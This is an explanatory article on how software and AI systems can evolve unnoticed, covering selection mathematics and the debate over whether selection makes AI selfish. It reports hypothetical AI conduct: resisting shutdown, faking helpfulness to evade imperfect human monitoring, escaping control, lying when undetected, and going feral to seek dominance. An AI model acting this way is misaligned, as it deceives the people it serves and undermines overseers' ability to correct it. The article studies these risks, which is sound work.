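# Evolution in software and AI systems that people cannot directly observe

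## What evolution means for software and AI, and why it can go unnoticed

Evolution is change in the inherited characteristics of a population over generations. Biologists developed the theory for living things, but it does not require cells or DNA, and researchers now apply it to computer programs, AI models and the written instructions that steer those models. People copy all of these, alter some of the copies and keep some longer than others. Samuel Butler wrote about evolving machines as early as 1872, in his novel *Erewhon*.

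Suppose a firm sells insurance through a hundred AI agents. They all run on the same language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives before its task. At the end of each month, the firm shuts down the twenty agents that earned least and starts twenty new ones. Each new agent gets the prompt of a randomly chosen survivor, with a few words changed. The manager does this as a cheap way to raise sales, and nobody at the firm thinks of it as breeding.

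Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated such a firm in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents solved arithmetic problems for simulated money, and when an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of a profitable agent's prompt replaced it. The researchers concede that the task is unrealistic, but argue that the replacement rule still captures what people do when they try several prompts, drop the poor ones and copy the good ones.

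### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which are the usual test for whether a population will evolve. The insurance firm meets all three principles.

- Variation: the members of the population differ. The firm's prompts differ by a few words, and some of those words change how an agent sells.
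- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents. A new agent starts with nearly the whole prompt of one survivor, so it behaves more like that survivor than like an agent picked at random.
- Differential reproduction: some variants leave more copies than others. The firm copies only survivors, so a prompt that sells well tends to leave more descendants.

Suppose ten of the hundred prompts tell the agent to warn customers that prices will rise soon, and the warning lifts sales enough to keep those ten out of the bottom twenty. After the first cull, ten of the eighty survivors carry the warning. On average, two or three of the twenty new agents inherit it, so its share of the population rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. If the edits don't change the warning, its share grows by a quarter every month, reaching about 30 percent after five months and passing 90 percent after ten. By then the firm is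 pressuring nearly all its customers, even though no one there decided to do so.

Lewontin's principles are very general because they specify no mechanism of inheritance. He noted that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through culture. The principles also don't require a struggle over scarce resources. If one strain of bacteria divides faster than another, its share of the population will grow even when there is more than enough broth for both. Similarly, if a firm had unlimited customers and never shut down an agent, its most-copied prompts would still make up a growing share of the prompts in use.

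The principles also have gaps, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith examined case by case in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). He argued that culling alone is not enough. If the firm shut down its worst agents and started no new ones, average sales would rise, but there would be no new generation to inherit anything. Lewontin's 1970 wording was also too strict, because it required fitness itself (the expected number of offspring, relative to others) to be heritable, when it is enough for the trait to be heritable. If tall individuals have more children and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many children anyone has.

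A more awkward gap is that copying itself can push a trait in one direction. Godfrey-Smith borrows an example from Robert Brandon in which the wealthy have more children and children resemble their parents, but children also tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents. The two effects can cancel exactly, so the population doesn't change even though all three conditions are met. The insurance firm could have the opposite problem. If whoever edits the prompts tends to add words, the prompts will get longer whether or not long prompts help sell insurance.

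### Selection, drift and design

A change in the firm's prompts is not by itself evidence of selection, in which inherited variants spread because they lead to more copies. Prompts can also change by chance, which biologists call drift. Suppose one agent happens to get several wealthy customers, and its prompt opens with "good day" where the others have "hello". The agent survives and the firm copies it, so the greeting spreads even though it didn't help sell any policies.

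The greeting could also spread because it sits in the same prompt as the warning about prices. It would then be a correlated trait, one that changes because of its link to another trait under selection. Godfrey-Smith handles both accident and linkage by requiring that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait are part of the cause of the differences in reproduction. He admits that these causes may be hard to establish. The firm's accounts list which prompts made money, but not which words in those prompts were responsible.

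One remedy is a neutral baseline, a comparison population with copying and variation but no selection. Pilgrim and colleagues ran one in which they removed agents and chose parents at random, while the same language model rewrote the prompts. Any trend in that population has to come from chance or from tendencies in how the model rewrites prompts.

Deliberate redesign is also different from selection. An engineer reads the transcripts, decides that agents should explain what a policy excludes, and adds that instruction to all hundred prompts at once. The instruction spreads without any variant being copied more than another. A rough way to tell redesign from selection is to ask what would have happened if the firm had chosen at random which agents to close and which to copy. The engineer's instruction would still be in every prompt, but the price warning would have had no tendency to rise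 above its original share of one in ten.

Design and selection often mix in practice. An engineer may write five candidate prompts and keep the one that produces the most sales. Godfrey-Smith counts this as evolution by natural selection because the conditions for it don't require variation to be random, though selection explains less of the outcome when someone has designed the variants with a goal in mind. He also considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant within biology.

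*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) divides adaptation more finely, into three processes. In the Darwinian process, inherited behaviour is fixed, and a population adapts only because better-suited individuals become more common. In the Lamarckian process, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the agent-directed process, individuals decide how many variants of themselves to try, generate and test them, and keep the best. The insurance firm's process is Darwinian as described, but it would become agent-directed if the firm's agents began to write and test their own prompts.

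### What machine systems can inherit

A model also changes during training, as an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as development, comparable to the growth of one animal. The evolving population consists of whole trained models and their lines of descent, which people copy, modify, deploy or abandon. Parts of the system around the model can also be inherited.

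Source code is the most familiar case. Programmers copy it when they download a project or paste part of it into another, and they change it by editing. Language models now do some of the editing. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the results and keep the successful changes for later generations.

Copying a model's weights is as easy as copying any file, and the copy is exact. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a model which replicates only by copying its own file cannot evolve, because the copies never differ. That is right for the descendants of a single model, but a population that starts with many different models could still shift towards the ones people copy most, until the differences ran out. New differences come from fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, and from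 merging, which combines the weights of several models. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects more broadly that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI, because many AI models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate variation. This seems a fair description of a weight file on a disk, but it fits the material around the file less well.

System prompts are plain text, so anyone can copy and paste one, edit it by hand, or ask a language model to rewrite it, as Pilgrim and colleagues did.

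Many agents also keep memories, which are notes from earlier tasks, and tools, such as small programs they can call. An operator copies these by starting a new agent with an old agent's files. Agents also change their memories and tools as they work, so what one agent learned can pass directly to the next. This is Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian process. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run.

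Training data is the least obvious channel of inheritance. A model produces text or labels, a developer trains a later model on them, and the later model picks up some of the earlier one's behaviour. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020), in *Differential Replication in Machine Learning*, ranked such channels by how much access they require. At the weak end, two models learn from the same dataset. In distillation, the new model learns from the old one's output probabilities as well as from the original data. What they call copying requires only the old model's final answers to artificial inputs, without its data or weights, so developers can derive a model from one whose internals they have never seen. Developers change what is inherited when they filter or mix the data, and imperfect learning changes it further. When Hintze trained a successor on samples from a small language model, the successor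 acquired only part of the earlier model's knowledge.

### Breeder and ecosystem settings

People can have more or less control over the same process of copying and selection. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, a critic of their warnings, accepts the distinction and, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), likens it to one he and Simon Friederich drew earlier between domestication and blind evolution. He and the three researchers disagree about whether AI meets the conditions for evolution in a way that makes it dangerous.

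The two settings are best treated as ends of a range, because people can lose control over the criteria and over the copying separately. The insurance firm is near the breeder end, since it chose profit as its measure and makes every copy itself. But customers already have some influence over what succeeds, because their purchases determine the profits. If the firm published its prompts and other sellers began to adapt them, it would lose control of the copying too. If agents could rent computers and start new agents without being told to, the firm would be close to the ecosystem end.

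Rana and Singh think the distinction will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They would assess five properties of a deployed system: whether it can create new instances on its own, what persists from one instance to the next, what makes the variants differ, what pressures sort them, and how much access it has to the outside world through channels such as browsers and cloud services.

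### Why the change can go unseen

Sometimes the generations are too short for anyone to watch. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, projected that several generations of AI could pass within minutes. If the insurance firm handed its monthly cull to a script that runs once a minute, the population would go through 3,600 generations in the sixty hours between Friday evening and Monday morning, and the staff would see none of the intermediate stages. At 25 years each, 3,600 human generations would take 90,000 years.

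Slow change is just as easy to miss if each step is small. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which change through weekly patches that few users notice, although a browser from the 1990s could do little more than display static pages. Engineers wrote those patches on purpose, so the example shows how small changes accumulate but is little evidence about selection. Selected changes accumulate in the same way. A prompt that grows by one percent a round doubles in length in seventy rounds, and no one comparing this month's version with last month's would see anything odd.

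Evolution can also go unnoticed because the agents belong to many different owners. If a thousand small shops each ran one agent, and their owners borrowed prompts from one another when sales were poor, one prompt might spread from fifty shops to six hundred over a year. Each owner who switched would remember a single replacement, and no one would have the count across all the shops that would show the trend. Public repositories record the ancestry of some AI models, but there may be no record of a prompt that shop owners share privately.

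Finally, people may be able to observe a whole population and still be unable to read what its members inherit. Evolved prompts are ordinary sentences, so Pilgrim and colleagues could read theirs. But weights are long lists of numbers, and comparing a parent's with its child's yields another list of numbers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will inevitably have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by how they behave, and that this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a fine-tuned model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. If the model otherwise sells well, the firm will copy it along with the flaw.

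### Studying machines as biologists study animals

Biologists have long studied populations whose ancestry they could not watch, and *Machine Behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) proposes applying their approach to machines. Its framework comes from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked four questions about any animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves, and how it evolved. For machines, function means the consequences that make a particular kind of machine more or less common, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Machine Behavior*.

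Each of the four questions about the insurance agents' price warning requires different evidence. An engineer can investigate the mechanism in a single agent by deleting the sentence and watching what happens. Explaining the warning's development requires knowing what the model learned in training and what the agent has since stored in memory. Evidence of its function comes from the monthly profits that keep agents with the warning running. Tracing its evolutionary history requires the prompts of agents that the firm shut down long ago, which a firm has little commercial reason to keep. Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that cover system prompts, memory states, tool libraries and model merges.

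## Mathematical models: how fast selection works and when it can be detected

Population genetics is the mathematical study of how the make-up of a population changes. Its simplest equations assume that each copy has one parent. This is true of most prompts and model files, but a merged model has several parents.

### The selection equation

Let p be the share of a population that carries some variant, such as the price warning in the insurance firm's prompts. The variant's odds are p/(1 − p), the number of copies with it for each copy without it. If a carrier leaves on average 1 + s copies for every one that a non-carrier leaves, the odds grow by that factor each generation:

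p′/(1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p/(1 − p)

Here p′ is the share one generation later. The selection coefficient, s, measures the advantage, so s = 0.01 means carriers leave 1 percent more copies than non-carriers. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, an open textbook chapter, derives the equation and notes that only the ratio of the two copying rates matters. If the firm copies every prompt twice as often, the odds change in the same way.

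After t generations the odds have grown by (1 + s) to the power t. The time that a given change takes is therefore

t = ln(final odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(1 + s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A variant that rises from 0.1 percent to 99.9 percent goes from odds of 1 to 999 to odds of 999 to 1, which is a 998,001-fold increase. How long that takes in calendar time depends on the length of a generation.

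| Advantage | Generations | At one a minute | At one a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | about 1,390 | 23 hours | 347 years |
| 10 percent | about 145 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 36 years |

*One-Locus Selection Models*, a set of University of British Columbia teaching notes, does the same calculation for a rise from 1 to 99 percent with a 1 percent advantage and gets 924 generations. So the variant spends about a third of the longer rise below 1 percent or above 99 percent, where few people would notice any change.

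The formula can also be used to estimate a mutation's advantage from an observed change in its frequency. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with an HIV-like virus. Within four weeks of treatment, a drug-resistant mutation went from undetectable to about 65 percent of the virus. Assuming one viral generation a day, an effective population of 150,000 and a single original mutant, the mutation would have needed an advantage of about 56 percent a day.

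This assumes a constant s, no mutation or migration, and a population large enough for chance to average out. At the insurance firm, s was not constant. The odds of the price warning grew by 29 percent in the first month, but by 40 percent once its share had reached 30 percent, because the same twenty closures then came from a smaller group of agents without the warning.

Measurements of selection also need clear units. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticised biologists for using the ratio of two growth rates as if it measured the advantage per generation. For organisms that divide in two, this overstates selection by a factor of about 1.44. Readers could not recover the correct figure from six of the nine articles Chevin reviewed. A claim that one prompt has a 1 percent advantage over another is just as hard to use if nobody says how long a generation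 lasts.

### Why slow change is hard to detect

In one generation, selection changes a variant's share by s × p(1 − p)/(1 + sp). When p is 10 percent and s is 1 percent, the share rises by about 0.09 percentage points.

An observer who can't count the whole population has to compare samples from two dates. The usual formula for the number of copies needed at each date is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

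where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares at the two dates. The 1.96 holds the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a rise from 10 to 10.09 percent, n is about 1.75 million.

Waiting longer between samples greatly reduces the number of copies needed, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the change in share. After ten generations, the share is 10.9 percent and detecting the change takes about 17,000 copies at each date. After a hundred generations, it is 23 percent and about 120 copies are enough. A hundred generations takes less than two hours in a population that turns over every minute, but 25 years in one that turns over every quarter.

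The formula assumes that the observer draws copies independently and at random from a much larger population, and classifies each one correctly. Real samples of software may fall well short of these assumptions. If one company runs 10,000 agents from a single prompt, counting all of them gives little more information than counting one.

With samples from many dates, researchers can plot the logarithm of the odds against time. Under constant selection, the points fall along a straight line whose slope gives s. *Differences in selective pressure on dhps and dhfr drug resistant mutations* does this for malaria parasites in western Kenya, using six years of samples and an assumed 17.3 parasite generations a year. *Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution* applies a similar method to bacteria that live inside fruit flies, and adds an error term for samples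 that vary more than random sampling predicts. One group of strains had a large disadvantage, but its size was uncertain, with an estimate of 26 percent a generation and a range of 18 to 35 percent.

*Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* recommends measuring the slope once a variant is fairly common, when chance matters less, and extrapolating to the rest of its spread. This works only if the variant's advantage doesn't depend on how common it is. It also can't show how the variant became common, which may have been by chance.

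### Drift and the chance of taking over

*Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, explains chance effects using the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift. The population has a fixed size, N, and each copy in the new generation gets a parent drawn at random from the old one. With selection, carriers of a favoured variant are 1 + s times as likely to be drawn as non-carriers.

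In a population of 1,000, drift typically moves the share of a variant that makes up 10 percent of the population up or down by about 0.95 percentage points in one generation. A 1 percent advantage adds only 0.09 points, about a tenth as much. Even counting every copy could not reveal the selection in one generation, because a full count removes sampling error but not drift. Over a hundred generations, selection would add 13 points, but drift alone would still typically move the share by about 9.

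Drift matters most for a new variant, which starts as a single copy. With no selection, its chance of eventually taking over is 1/N. Everyone in some distant generation will descend from just one of today's copies, and each copy is equally likely to be that ancestor. For a variant with a small advantage s, the chance is approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where e is about 2.718. In a population of 1,000, this gives:

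| Advantage of the new variant | Chance that it takes over |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.23 percent |
| 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 10 percent | 18 percent |

A variant with a 1 percent advantage is twenty times as likely to take over as a neutral one, but it still disappears 98 times out of 100. Most losses come early. About 36 percent of such variants leave no copies in the first generation, compared with 37 percent of neutral ones. The 1,390-generation rise calculated above starts at 0.1 percent, which is a single copy in this population, so it applies only to the 2 in 100 variants that take over.

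A takeover is therefore weak evidence of an advantage. If twenty neutral variants arise for every one with a 1 percent advantage, chance and selection will produce about the same number of takeovers. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many variants failed.

The table also assumes that copies vary only modestly in their number of descendants. Chevin warns that, for the same s, takeover chances can differ widely depending on how luck affects offspring numbers. Suppose a few prompts get hundreds of copies and most get none, so that the variance in offspring number is ten rather than the model's value of one. The favoured variant's chance of takeover then falls from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent, while the neutral variant's stays at 0.1 percent. Such uneven copying makes selection less effective and harder to detect.

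### The Price equation

So far copying has been perfect. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, allows for copies that differ from their parents, and Hendrycks uses it in his argument about AI. It splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

- z is the value of the trait in a given lineage, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.
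- w is the number of copies the lineage leaves, and w̄ is the average of w across lineages.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between copies and trait. It is positive if lineages with more of the trait leave more copies.
- Δz is the difference between a lineage's copies and their parent. E takes the average across lineages, and multiplying by w gives more weight to lineages that leave more copies.

Suppose the insurance firm has three prompts, and the trait is the number of lines explaining what the policies cover. Prompts with more of these lines sell more policies, so the firm copies them more. But the language model that rewrites each copy drops three of these lines.

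| Lineage | Lines in parent (z) | Copies left (w) | Lines in each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 16 | 3 | 13 |

The parents average 10 lines and leave an average of 2 copies each. The product w × z averages (4 + 20 + 48)/3 = 24, and subtracting the product of the averages, 2 × 10, gives a covariance of 4. Dividing by 2 gives the first term, +2, so selection would have raised the average to 12 lines if copying were perfect. Every copy loses three lines, so the second term is −3. The new average is 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 lines, which matches the average calculated directly from the table, (1 + 7 + 7 + 13 + 13 + 13)/6 = 9.

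The market favored explanations, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude the opposite. To find the error, they would need to know which copy came from which parent.

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any population whatever the payoffs are. For the same reason, it can't predict the next generation without further assumptions about w and Δz. It also doesn't separate selection from luck. If prompt C had left three copies because its agent happened to meet rich customers, the covariance would still be 4.

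### Correlated traits

A correlated trait, such as a greeting that shares a prompt with the price warning, can make the first term of the Price equation positive without affecting copying itself. Call the trait under selection x and the linked trait y. If copying is unbiased and x is the only trait that affects the number of copies, then

Δȳ = (G_xy ÷ G_xx) × Δx̄

G_xx is the variance of the inherited part of x, and G_xy is the covariance between the inherited parts of x and y.

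In this example, x is an agent's monthly sales and y is complaints per hundred customers, with G_xx = 25 and G_xy = 5. If selection raises average sales by 2 in a round, complaints rise by (5 ÷ 25) × 2 = 0.4. After ten rounds, the firm sells 20 more policies per agent a month and gets 4 more complaints per hundred customers, even if it has never counted complaints. If the covariance G_xy were negative, complaints would fall.

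This forecast holds only while the traits continue to covary. If complaints rise because pushy selling closes sales, the link will probably last. If the two traits occur together only because they were inherited in the same prompt, one edit can separate them. At least one experiment with language-model agents has produced a correlated response, in which selection on one trait also changed another.

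### When all copies share the same luck

Fitness, defined as the expected number of copies, is a good guide when each copy succeeds or fails independently. Copies of one AI model often succeed or fail together because they share the same weights and face the same market changes. Three papers from November 2026 study this case using a model that Thomas Brennan of Harvard Law School and the MIT economist Andrew Lo published in 2011.

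*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20 percent. The reward is the same for every copy in a generation. Copies that make the rewarded choice leave a fixed number of descendants, and the rest leave none.

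An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, which pays off 80 percent of the time. But a lineage in which every copy does this dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, after five generations on average. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80 percent of its copies choose the task and 20 percent choose conduct, although each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time. If the same choice pays off for every copy in only half of the generations, and outcomes are independent in the rest, the best split is 88 to 12. If outcomes are always independent, always choosing the task is best.

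The 80–20 split depends heavily on the assumption that losers leave no copies. Under the general formula for this type of model, always choosing the task becomes the best policy once losers leave at least a quarter as many copies as winners. The all-or-nothing case is extreme, since an AI product that misjudges a situation may lose only some of its customers.

Brennan and colleagues also show that selection can look exactly like learning. Suppose that lineages with every possible fixed split start out equally common, and that the environment rewards the task in eight of the first ten generations. The population's average will then be 75 percent task. A single lineage that started at 50–50 and adjusted by counting past rewards would reach the same 75 percent, so an observer who sees only average behaviour cannot tell selection from learning.

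### Humans and AI on different time scales

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply the idea of shared luck to the relation between AI and people. In their model, each AI instance either spends part of its resources on a service to humans ("aligned behaviour") or puts everything into making more copies. Occasionally a failure hits a whole lineage at once, and humans are more likely to restore the instances that helped them, so helping acts as insurance against such failures.

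In the simplest version, humans identify helpful instances perfectly but reward them only by restoring them, and the AI can't restore itself. Selection favours an aligned share equal to the chance of a failure in each generation divided by the fraction of its resources an instance uses to help, up to 100 percent. If failures occur in 2 percent of generations and helping takes 10 percent of an instance's resources, the favoured share is 20 percent. If the AI can also repair itself, the favoured share drops to zero once its repair capacity reaches about a fifth of what humans provide.

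An AI generation here is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao put at three months to a year. Between 25 and 120 of these fit into one human generation, so AI lineages can change a great deal in that time. Suppose people stop favouring helpful instances altogether, failures are rare, and helping lowers an instance's fitness by 5 percent. The ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed instances then falls by about 5 percent each AI generation. If the two types start out equally common, the aligned type makes up about 7 percent of the population after 50 AI generations.

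Erosion is much slower when people keep preferentially restoring helpful instances, because the competing types then grow at similar rates. Lo and Zhao simulated 40 AI generations under human control, with penalties for self-directed behaviour and rewards for helping, and then removed the penalties and rewards. Over the next 50 AI generations, equal to one human generation of 25 years, the average aligned share was at least 87 percent in all three cases. The shares that selection would eventually sustain were much lower, at 48, 38 and 20 percent. The median time to come within five percentage points of those values ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years. Someone who checked 25 years after control ended would therefore find mostly helpful AI in all three populations, even the one falling towards 20 percent.

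Behaviour can also mislead while humans are still in control. In another version of the model, humans cut the copying of instances they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge 10 percent of instances. Helping takes 10 percent of resources, faking it takes 15 percent and escaping human control takes 20 percent. Real helpfulness wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of an instance's copies. Self-directed behaviour wins if the penalty is smaller, while a larger penalty favours fakers because humans sometimes penalise honest instances by mistake but never penalise fakers.

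Lo and Zhao chose the payoffs that produce these results, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. If faking help lowered a system's payoff less than helping did, for example, no penalty would make selection favour real helpfulness. To test how much the numbers matter, they drew 400,000 random combinations of assumptions and counted how often selection would sustain enough aligned behaviour for humans to thrive. It did so in 2.4 percent of combinations under their baseline ranges and in 99.7 percent when they loosened four of the ranges together. Modest rewards for helping in normal times raised the baseline figure to 36 percent. Neither extreme is much of a guide to the real world, since nobody has measured how often such failures occur or how much helping lowers a system's payoff.

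The insurance effect also requires instances of one lineage to act independently, so that some help while others don't. If they all act alike, selection favours either complete alignment or none. This seriously limits how well the effect applies to AI, because copies of one model with the same instructions will often make the same choice.

### Inherited learning and self-directed search

The three processes that Lo and Zhao distinguish in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* differ greatly in speed. Their example again uses two actions and all-or-nothing payoffs. A sudden change in the environment raises the best share of copies taking the first action from 40 to 60 percent, when only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population has recovered 99 percent of the growth it was losing through outdated behaviour.

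Darwinian selection takes about 145 generations to bring the better-adapted lineage to 90 percent of the population, and the lineage is still rare for most of that time. The selection equation gives a similar figure of about 141 generations, based on the ratio of that lineage to the rest of the population growing by about 8.4 percent in a typical generation.

With Lamarckian learning, each generation passes on behaviour that is 10 percent closer to the new optimum. This reduces the time to 22 generations, almost regardless of how rare the adapted lineage was at the start. Because the model has no mutation, selection alone could not produce the right behaviour if no individual had it to begin with, but learning could.

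Agents that direct their own search are faster still. In each generation, they try a variant that closes a random fraction of the remaining gap, up to half, and then learn as before. They take 6.2 generations, or 3.9 if they try ten variants and keep the best.

The speed of a change is therefore a clue to its cause. For selection alone to spread a behaviour from one in 10,000 systems to 90 percent of them in six generations, each system with the behaviour would have to leave nearly seven times as many copies per generation as each system without it. If there is no sign of such a large difference in copying, learning or deliberate redesign is the better explanation.

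The ranking depends on the assumed rates of learning as well as the payoffs. In this example, learning must close more than 7.8 percent of the gap per generation to outpace selection in the long run, and the assumed rate of 10 percent is only slightly higher. The model also assumes that every variant the agents try is an improvement.

Lo and Zhao drop that last assumption in a version where the evaluator has the wrong target. The agents approach the wrong target as quickly as they would the right one, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. Selection still acts on real results, so the rare lineage with the right behaviour eventually outgrows the others. But the closer the wrong target is to the right one, the smaller that lineage's advantage. If the evaluator aimed for 58 percent instead of 60, the selection equation implies that the correction would take about 14,000 generations.

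## Theoretical arguments: would selection make AI systems dangerous?

Population genetics can show how fast a trait spreads once it leads to more copies, but not which traits will do so. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a prediction about that in 2023. He argued that the AI systems that spread furthest will tend to be selfish, and that people will lose control to them. His argument has six steps:

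1. Companies and states compete by using AI, and they adapt it to many purposes, so there will be many AI systems that differ from one another.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate whatever worked.
3. Some systems spread more than others, so natural selection acts on AI.
4. Competition weakens people's efforts to choose safe systems, and largely decides which systems spread.
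5. Selection under these conditions favours selfish behaviour.
6. Selfish systems that are more capable than people will take over decisions and resist correction, so people lose influence over the future.

Hendrycks doesn't treat this outcome as certain. He thinks unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives it. In a set of lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) summarizes the argument less carefully. He writes that natural selection "may" be a dominant force in AI development, but concludes that future AI agents "will" have selfish tendencies.

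Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no malice or intention. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of a person. An AI that begs its users not to turn it off is selfish too, if the begging keeps it running. He also counts an AI as selfish if it helps other AIs but not humans.

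Selfish AI agents could gain an advantage from having weaker constraints. Suppose half of the insurance firm's agents are instructed never to break the law, while the other half are instructed not to get caught. The two groups behave alike most of the time, but only the second can tell a profitable lie when it would go undetected, so that group should earn more in the long run. Selfish agents could also benefit from being hard to remove. If one agent is easy to switch off and another has become part of the billing system, the manager will probably remove the first one first.

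Hendrycks argues that the usual reasons animals help one another won't protect people from AI. Animals return favours, but an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from human favours. Lo and Zhao's model gave a similar result for AI that could repair itself. Animals also help their relatives. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours such help when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. AI systems share far more inherited information with one another than with people, so by this rule they would favour other AIs.

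### Does competition override human choice?

The first three steps are easy to accept. Hendrycks lists car designs and musical genres among the things that meet Lewontin's conditions, and he doesn't claim that all such things are dangerous. The argument depends most on the claim that competition, rather than human judgement about safety, determines which AI systems spread. If human judgement determined this instead, people could stop copying selfish systems.

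Hendrycks defends this claim in an appendix, arguing that people who choose between AI systems are often under pressure, so they choose what keeps them competitive rather than what they would ideally want. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development can be seen as natural selection, and that distinguishing natural from artificial selection isn't useful here. In his view, anyone who expects selection to be weak has to argue that AI will adapt slowly, that there won't be many different agents, and that competition will be mild.

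His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as it has improved. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, and later language models acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weak evidence that they would tolerate selfishness, since an opaque program that plays better chess still does what its owner wants.

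### The comparison with domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that places populations on several scales between marginal cases and textbook Darwinian evolution. They expect AI to fall well short of the textbook case on at least three of these scales.

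| | Textbook Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large redesigns by engineers who can foresee some of the effects |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rival lineages, as companies borrow ideas |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | People choose with aims in mind |

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective when lineages borrow heavily from one another. Bacteria are a counterexample. They can acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages, without waiting for the right mutation, as the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks notes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. Borrowing makes ancestry harder to trace, but both borrowing and engineers' foresight can speed up adaptation.

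The remaining question is who does the selecting, which Boudry and Friederich also consider the most important question. They compare AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. These dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, yet selection has made them less selfish.

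Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that AI will undergo natural selection. But he relies on the narrow meaning, in which nobody directs the process, to conclude that AI will become selfish. This is a fair criticism of his examples from nature, such as cuckoos and lions that kill their rivals' cubs. It does not apply in the same way to his point about weakly constrained agents, which concerns what people choose to buy.

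Boudry and Friederich answer that point with examples from other risky technologies. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards, and accidents could ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich argue that nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

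These cases show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. But competition is less likely to discourage harm that customers can't see. A plane crash is public, and everyone knows whose plane it was, while the insurance firm's customers may never find out that the warning about rising prices was false.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a nuclear reactor and that its inner workings are more opaque. But they argue that a wider range of uses will bring more kinds of testing, and that people bred animals and plants for centuries without understanding genetics, though they note that some of the potatoes bred this way were poisonous. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI for lethality just as people have bred dogs to fight.

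### When domestication ends

A domesticated population goes feral when people lose control of its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably evolve to protect themselves and seek dominance if they went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money over many generations.

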